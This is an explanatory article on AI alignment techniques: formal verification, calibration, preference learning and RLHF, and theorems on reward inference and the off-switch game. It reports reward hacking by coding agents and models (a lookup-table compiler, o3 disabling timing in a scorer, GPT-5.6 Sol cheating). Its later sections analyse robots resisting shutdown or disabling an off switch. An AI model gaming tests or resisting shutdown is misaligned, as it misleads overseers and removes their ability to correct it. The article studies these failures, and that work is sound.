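# Formal verification, calibrated uncertainty and preference learning in AI alignment

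## The alignment problem and the three techniques

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, its users or the people it affects want, and not something that merely resembles it. Three technical fields, all older than today's AI systems, offer tools for the task. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Calibration makes a system's stated confidence match how often it is right. Preference learning infers from people's choices what they want. Each field has theorems and working software, but much of that work concerns things far simpler than the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. How much of it applies to these models is an open question.

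### The alignment problem

A C compiler turns source code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise files with little supervision, to write one. The agents had a written description of the compiler and a suite of tests, and they tried to raise the share of tests passed. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex reached 97 per cent. It had run the test programs through an existing compiler, saved the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table, and written a "compiler" that looked up each incoming program and returned the saved result. It scored 0 per cent on a second suite that the researchers had kept hidden.

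The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent was working correctly when it dropped the compiler, because its objective was the visible score and the table scored higher.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here the visible tests were a poor substitute for one. The result is what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores high on a measure but defeats its purpose. Such blatant cases were rare in the experiment. More often an agent built parts that worked individually but failed together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Some of these failures are surely due to inability. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features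 to the visible suite, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

The problem is older than language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon indefinitely, knocking over targets as they reappeared. It never finished the course but outscored human players by 20 per cent on average. The agent had no concept of a race, so ignorance could explain the failure.

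Ignorance of the user's intention is now a weaker explanation for misaligned behaviour. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. The code o3 wrote searched the scoring program's memory for the answer already computed there, returned it, and disabled the timing. When asked afterwards whether this fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so awareness does not explain every case either.

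A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same test software. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Cheating made this estimate unreliable, since it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

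### Formal verification

A specification for a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number x might require that the result is never negative and is either x or −x. The program returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The proof has two cases. When x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero and is one of the two permitted answers. When x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative and is the other permitted answer. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs without anyone running the program.

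A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Suppose a programmer has mistakenly added a line that returns 7 when x is 1,000,003. Tests on −3, 0 and 5 all pass. A computer that stores whole numbers in 64 bits can represent about 18 quintillion of them, and at a billion tests a second it would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The proof fails immediately, because the extra line creates a third case in which the result is neither x nor −x.

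Software can do much of this work. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, the programmer writes the specification as annotations beside the code, and the checker tries to prove that the code meets the specification. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check each step of a formal proof on any mathematical subject. The most important property of a checker is soundness. A sound checker never approves a system that violates the specification, though it may fail to approve one that meets it.

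Dafny's guide includes an important proviso that the annotations have to be correct. If the specification above required only that the result is never negative, a program that returns 0 for every input could be proved correct. The proof also assumes that every negative number has a positive counterpart. In Java, the lowest 64-bit integer has none, so the same two-line program returns it unchanged, still negative.

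Compilers offer a fair comparison of proof and testing on real software. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes three years of work with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. The paper reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code from some valid input. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. According to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), CompCert had none of the errors that testing found in the middle stages of all the other compilers. The wrong-code errors that testing did find in CompCert came from parts that nobody had proved correct.

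### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a share p of the claims made at that level turn out to be true. If she assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of 100 claims and 70 come true, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. The same definition applies to a language model that gives a probability with each answer.

The error costs money for someone who gains 1 when he acts on a correct claim and loses 4 when he acts on a false one. He breaks even when 80 per cent of the claims are correct. If he trusts the forecaster's 90 per cent, he expects to gain 0.5 per claim (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4). At her true rate of 70 per cent, he loses an average of 0.5 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4). If her record is stable, he can correct for this by reading every 90 as a 70, without her learning anything new about the world.

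Calibration guarantees little by itself. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of any single claim, and a model that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on harder or less familiar questions. Researchers have several ways to measure the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A related method, conformal prediction, turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

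### Preference learning

People often cannot write down what makes an answer good, yet can tell which of two answers they prefer. Preference learning works backwards from such choices. Its standard tool is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each option a number, its reward, and makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference between the two rewards:

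$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which gives 50 per cent when the rewards are equal. The logarithm of the odds gives the difference in reward, so rewards can be inferred from choices. If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward is ln 3, about 1.10. If they also choose B over C 75 per cent of the time, the differences add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that 90 per cent will choose A over C, even if no one has been asked to compare the two.

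The model is useful because it can fill in missing comparisons, but this ability depends on an assumption that real people can violate. The formula also loses information. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of its predictions, and a figure of 75 per cent could mean either that one person wavers, choosing A three times in four, or that three people in four firmly prefer A.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the formula to language models. First, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

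Next they fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. They adjust it until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its scores, gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.29 when the preferred answer was given a 75 per cent chance and 1.39 when it was given 25 per cent.

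Then they train the language model to write answers that score well. Training maximises the average, over many requests x and answers y, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave it, and β a price that the developers set. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β points. This charge for drifting exists because the reward model has learned from answers of the kind the starting model writes. Far from those, its scores are extrapolations, and hard training will seek out the ones that err on the high side. The score then rises while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is the lookup-table compiler again, with a learned score in place of the tests.

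### How the three fit together

The grouping owes much to a research agenda that *AI Magazine* published in 2015 and that formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They wrote that a verification theorem always has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still go wrong because φ is false, as with the Java numbers above, or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and so empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

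No proof can rule out the second failure, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ. Russell and colleagues therefore put inferring preferences from behaviour under validity, as a way to get a better ψ. Their agenda has no separate section on calibration. The closest topic it covers is statistical bounds for learning systems, which in their view needed prohibitively large samples to be meaningful.

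The three techniques could be combined in the vacuum cleaner. Its owners compare pairs of recordings, and a reward model fitted to their choices should rank a clean floor above a busy robot. Preference learning thus supplies a specification. The reward model also estimates the probability that the owners would approve of an action, say 95 per cent. If these probabilities are calibrated, the designers know how far to trust the specification, and can have the robot ask whenever the probability falls below some level. They can then use formal verification to prove that the control program never takes an action below that level without asking.

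Each of these steps can fail. If no recording showed a robot emptying its container on the carpet, the score for that action is a guess, and the stated confidence in that score may be wrong. The proof would still succeed, but for a specification that allows the robot to dump its container there.

Ten years after the agenda, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, kept the same division into two questions. It said that formal verification could give a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Since the start of this decade, several research groups have proposed combining all three techniques to provide that assurance.

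### What would count as evidence

A result from one of the three fields counts as transferred here when someone has shown that its assumptions are met and that it holds on the kind of AI systems people are trying to align. CompCert's proof has not transferred, since it concerns a compiler that people designed stage by stage. The Bradley-Terry model is harder to classify. Developers routinely apply it to language models, but it assumes that choices depend only on differences in reward, and its wide use is not evidence that this assumption holds.

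Evidence on transfer comes in several kinds. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They sort the evidence in these arguments into seven overlapping families, including formal methods, empirical tests, field data and expert judgement.

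A theorem settles a question permanently, within its assumptions. It can also establish that no method of a certain kind will ever work. Only observation can show whether the assumptions describe a real system.

An experiment can establish cause and effect under the conditions tried. METR varied the instructions for one task and ran o3 twenty times with each version. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. This is good evidence about how the wording of one prompt affects one model on one task. Zhao and colleagues concede that their hidden tests are also finite, so a small gap does not prove a program correct.

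A record of use covers conditions that nobody would think to test in a laboratory, but it has no control group and contains only the failures that somebody noticed. When METR compared two ways of finding reward hacking on the same set of runs, each missed cases that the other found. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that seeing far fewer visible faults in later models might increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

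Expert surveys show what informed people believe and how widely they differ, and on some questions there is little other evidence. According to the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments and quoted by Song and colleagues, some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within the next several years, while others consider it likely.

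## Theorems on what human choices reveal about preferences

Several theorems establish how much preference learning can find out about people's rewards from their choices, even with unlimited data.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from her behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the simplest case, in which the person always acts optimally. Even then, many rewards explain her behaviour equally well. Suppose a commuter always takes the train instead of the bus. The train may be worth 1 to her and the bus 0, or they may be worth 100 and 99. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every choice is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward that favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives by as much as possible. They called this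 a heuristic, and the commuter's behaviour doesn't show that her real reward has this property.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large this set is for several kinds of data. Two changes to a reward are especially hard to detect. Potential shaping moves reward around along the way. Add 5 points for entering a park and subtract 5 for leaving it, and every walk home through the park has the same total as before. In general, the new reward is

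$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the action a leads from situation s to situation s′, Φ gives each situation any number at all (here 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere), and γ is the discount on rewards that come one step later (here 1, meaning no discount).

Redistribution changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a driver can take a main road worth 6 or a shortcut that is clear half the time. If the shortcut is worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, it averages 5, and she takes the main road. She would do the same if the shortcut were worth 0 when clear and 10 when blocked.

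| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data untouched |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that shows every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with random errors, which are rarer the more they cost | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Multiplying every reward by a positive number; in some environments, many other changes that keep the rewards in the same order |
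| Comparisons of such stretches that follow the Bradley-Terry formula | None, for events that can happen |

People who sometimes err reveal more about their preferences than people who never do. If someone always picks A over B and B over C, her choices show the order of her preferences but not whether she would rather have B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If she instead picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 99 per cent of the time, the formula puts the gap between A and B at 0.41 and the gap between B and C at 4.60, so B for certain is clearly better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this gain depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

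Reward models for chatbots get less out of the formula. Adding one number to every reward never changes its predictions, and since annotators compare only answers to the same request, that number c(x) can be different for every request x:

$$[r(x,y_A) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_B) + c(x)] = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

This ambiguity does no harm in RLHF, because training only compares answers to the same request. But it matters to a designer who wants to set a threshold for acceptable answers, because a score of 3 may be good for one request and terrible for another. A comparison also never reveals that both answers were unacceptable. The robot vacuum cleaner described earlier, which asks its owners whenever their approval is too unlikely, would therefore need its owners to judge individual actions as well as compare them.

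An ambiguity that is harmless in one place can cause mistakes in another. A system that learns from the driver cannot distinguish her sensible reward from the absurd one, but this doesn't matter as long as the shortcut is clear half the time. In a town where it is clear nine days in ten, the shortcut averages 9 under the sensible reward and 1 under the absurd one, so a system with the absurd reward would stay on the main road. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the chances of an action's outcomes change, the average reward the system has learned for that action could be any number. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, it cannot be redistributed among outcomes, and this particular problem disappears.

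### A goal and a way of pursuing it

The results so far assume that the learner knows how a person turns her reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats behaviour π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases.

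A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may want to win and have overlooked the threat, may want to lose and be playing well, or may want nothing and be moving by rote. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a map from rewards to behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is will fit every reward.

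Machine learning researchers usually deal with such results by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both planner and reward. Given the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines that apply the planner to the reward produce a program that writes out π. A few more lines then turn π into an absurd pair, such as a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero, or a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. These absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

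The same method gives a worse result if we negate both the true reward and the true planner. It then describes a chess player who wants to lose and who pursues every goal by doing the opposite of what would achieve it. Her moves are identical and the program is barely longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

Parts of the argument fall short of proof. The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing out how intricate human bias is. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner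 would have to contain all such figures. The more troubling result, the one about opposite goals, does not depend on the conjecture.

### Wrong assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong. These judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine might need only a few of these assumptions.

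One common assumption is that people err at random, and less often when an error would lose more value. Formally, the probability of choosing an option worth v is proportional to e^(kv), where k measures how strongly choices depend on value. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the assumption about the person's errors is true, only potential shaping and redistribution remain undetected. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that neither changes which of two ways of behaving is better in a given environment, so the learner will rank every way of behaving there as the person's real reward does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also offer a way to resolve the ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, for people whose behaviour includes some deliberate randomness.

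Real errors are often systematic. For example, a smoker may want to quit but smoke on nine evenings out of ten. If we assumed that her errors were random and that k was 1, we would conclude that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than abstaining. Ten more years of the same behavior would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Skalse and Abate asked when a learner can find an acceptable reward despite a wrong assumption about how people turn rewards into behaviour. The learner assumes that people do this according to f, but they actually do it according to g. It chooses a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. If the learner would find an acceptable reward were f correct, it will still find one under g only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R, where t is some harmless change to the reward.

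A wrong value of k passes this test, because a person with k = 2 behaves exactly like one with k = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is better. The smoker's case fails it, because she behaves like a randomly erring person with the opposite preference, so the learner infers the opposite of what she wants.

This test shows only whether the inferred reward is right or wrong. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward is from the true one, on a scale where zero means that both rank all behaviour alike. Their analysis suggests that a very slight mistake in the assumed model can cause a very large error in the reward, but experiments are needed to find out how large the error usually is with real people's biases.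 Skalse and Abate cite work that found detectable differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated under the standard assumptions.

### Disagreement among people

Reward models are usually trained on the pooled choices of many people, with no record of who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as who made the choice.

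Suppose 60 per cent of annotators gain 1 unit of welfare if a chatbot gives answer A instead of B, and 40 per cent lose 10. Each annotator always picks the answer that is better for her. A then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours A by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But giving A instead of B changes average welfare by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The fitted reward would be the same if the annotators in the minority each lost 1,000.

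Noise helps here too. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own gains and losses, those who gain 1 from A pick it only 73 per cent of the time, and those who lose 10 from it almost never pick it. A then wins 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward is now higher for B, though only by 0.25.

With more than two answers, the fit ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. One known weakness of this voting rule is that it can reward dishonesty, since an annotator can help her favourite answer by marking down its strongest rival in every comparison.

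The ranking does match average welfare if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Poorer students need that information to see how they can afford college, but RLHF would train the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons of this kind, even with an unlimited number of them.

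Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for the effects of hidden context in real data. They used an Anthropic dataset that mixes comparisons by annotators judging helpfulness with comparisons by annotators judging harmlessness, and they tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the jailbreaks. The figure was 4 per cent after training only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25 per cent after training on the mixture. The researchers next trained a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores, wide where the annotators' choices conflicted, and judged each answer by the bottom of its spread. This lowered the figure from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per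 cent. These results are good evidence that hidden context affects real reward models, but weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

Average welfare is a debatable standard. Calculating the figure of 3.4 requires assuming that one person's gain and another's loss are on a common scale. A system that maximises the average also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be quite dangerous.

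### How far RLHF can fall short of average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) accept average welfare as a minimum requirement and calculate how much of it a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any permitted model could achieve to the average welfare the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average welfare they could have had.

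Their setting is generous to the learner. It has comparisons from an unlimited number of people and only one request to deal with. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows her own Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness k. Even so, if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

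If people pick their worst option over their best 1 per cent of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

For example, suppose 2.3 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special answer, the majority only very slightly favours the others, and the two effects cancel. Choices between any two answers therefore split 50–50, so the data cannot show which answer is special, even though that answer yields 2.3 times as much average welfare as any other.

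RLHF can do worse than this limit. If nothing restricts how far the trained model can drift from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 5.5 at k = 4.6. For large k, it can reach at least about k, which is twice the limit. In practice developers restrict drift, and Gölz and colleagues constructed cases with such a restriction in which the distortion grows exponentially with k. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any k. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a model whose answers win at least half of all comparisons against any other permitted model. Its distortion stays within the limit in all of these settings.

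The exponential cases arise because most of their comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never writes. The fitted rewards are accurate for that answer but poor for the ones the model has to choose between. In basic RLHF, the starting model writes the answers that people compare. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can still reach about k in that situation, but they leave open how large it can get. The exponential result is therefore most relevant to developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers. All these figures are worst cases, and the average loss among real users could be much smaller. Real reward models also have to generalise from one request to another, which can add errors that the theorems don't cover.

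### Whether preferences are the right target

These theorems concern how well a system can satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making this the aim of alignment. They criticise a cluster of views that define alignment with one person as satisfying her preferences as far as possible, and alignment with many people as satisfying some aggregate of their preferences. They think problems such as antisocial or changing preferences have no real solution as long as preferences are treated as basic.

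A smoker may prefer a cigarette tonight but prefer in general to be a non-smoker. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several such levels, and that it is unclear which should have authority. It adds that people partly form their preferences during an interaction. A chatbot could then satisfy its users perfectly by changing what they want, and defining alignment as satisfying preferences would not distinguish this chatbot from one that respects its users.

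The strongest answer is to treat preferences as evidence about the target. Even if an AI system ought to serve people's interests, or the values they would hold on reflection, its developers will learn much about these from what people say and choose. They can ask the smoker which kind of life she prefers as well as what she wants tonight, and they can ask people to compare rules for how a chatbot may try to influence them. This answer defends preference learning as a method but gives up the claim that alignment means satisfying preferences. It also adds a second inference, from preferences to values, to the one from choices to preferences. Observation alone will not supply the assumptions for either.

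Every impossibility result above holds even when the learner has unlimited data of one kind. More of the same data will not overcome these limits, but data of another kind may. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources narrows the set of possible rewards whenever each source rules out something that the other permits. Several comparisons from the same person could help reveal who belongs to an overlooked minority. If people could accurately report how much they gain from an answer, not just which answer they prefer, ordinary regression would recover average welfare. Separating goals from planners is harder, because a goal and its opposite can both fit everything a person does in any number of environments.

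## Theorems on agents that are unsure of their goal

A person's choices never completely settle what she wants, so an agent that learns its goal from people should remain unsure of it. Several researchers have tried to make this uncertainty useful. If an agent aims to benefit people but may be wrong about what benefits them, it has a reason to let them stop it. The strength of this reason depends on whether the agent's uncertainty is calibrated.

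### The off-switch game

Almost any fixed goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies a robot that aims to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what benefits her.

In their game, the robot is considering a single action whose value to the person is U. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let her decide. A person who never errs allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, acting is worth E[U] and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

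$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the action in the bad case. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

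$$7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e$$

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. This robot would defer to someone whose decisions are only slightly better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the robot wrongly gives the good case a probability of 0.99. It values acting at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if e is below about 0.02. If the person errs one time in ten, the robot acts and expects to gain 9.7, but it gains only 1 on average, and waiting would have gained 5.7. Too little confidence also reduces the robot's gain. If it gives the good case a probability of 0.5, it switches itself off when e is above one third, even where waiting would have had a positive expected gain.

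Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The robot was most valuable to the person when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

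$$\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to U. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If lightning struck the switch instead of a person pressing it, the slope would be zero and waiting would never pay. A toddler alone in a self-driving car is a similar case, since the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's decisions say little about U. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

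The game is greatly simplified. The robot loses nothing by waiting, there is only one decision, and the robot learns about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last simplification an important limitation.

### Learning the goal from a person

The off-switch game is a small case of a general model that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had defined a few months earlier. A person and a robot act in the same environment over many steps and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches the person, who acts as if she were alone. In the cooperative version, both do better if she teaches and the robot asks questions.

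Suppose a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she favours staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

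The best joint strategy requires the robot to track only the current situation and its probabilities for θ, which makes the strategy far easier to compute than in most games where the players know different things. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. A practical difficulty remains because designers can program only the robot's half of a joint strategy.

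Another theorem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* matters more for safety. Once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to act as if θ equaled its average under the robot's beliefs. At that point, a robot that considers every value from 0 to 1/3 equally likely behaves exactly like one that is certain θ is 1/6. In this model, uncertainty makes a robot cautious only while it expects to learn more.

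### Errors in the robot's model

A robot that always obeys a person can serve them less well than one that sometimes disobeys. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The second robot can still follow any order, so if its beliefs are correct, it does at least as well on average. They proved that the best robot follows every order only if the person never gives a wrong one. For example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who has switched to manual driving by accident.

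The advantage can reverse if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. If a car's model of its owner covers journey time and comfort but not ice, her order to slow down on an icy road looks like a mistake. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features made the safer error of obeying more than they needed to, and they still did better than the robot that followed every order.

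Milli and colleagues therefore proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and records how often it would have followed a first order if it had acted on its own inference from that order. With a correct model this should happen nearly every time, so if the share is low, the robot goes on obeying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that such a test would miss some errors. If the robot's model treats two different actions as one, the robot may predict the person's orders perfectly and still always carry out the worse action.

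Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. A robot can take a safe path worth 1 to a person or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10 per cent of cases the programmer has typed 2 + 52θ by mistake. The faulty robot values the risky path at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person orders and ignores an instruction to shut down on the way. If θ is 1, she loses 50. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5 per cent of cases, so her average loss from them is 2.5. Since the robot can never gain her more than 2, she would be better off without it.

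The off-switch theorem offers no guarantee here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for situations in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior. He would rather have a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify formally. In the example, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions raises the average outcome to 0.9. But if the faulty version of the robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down doesn't reliably fix this, because the robot will then avoid the button for even a trivial benefit. A proof that the module works is therefore not enough unless the robot also has a reason to keep the module. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe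 such a system within the cooperative model.

A later paper, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), gives conditions under which a robot of this kind shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks unnecessarily and that the robot knows what she has observed.

### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with no errors in its model may stop deferring. The best-known version of this objection is an essay on "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

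In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Suppose it could also disable the switch, study people and then decide for itself, with probability d of being wrong. In the numerical example, the expected value of doing this is 7 − 13d, which is higher than that of waiting whenever d is smaller than e. A robot that expects to become a better judge than the person therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

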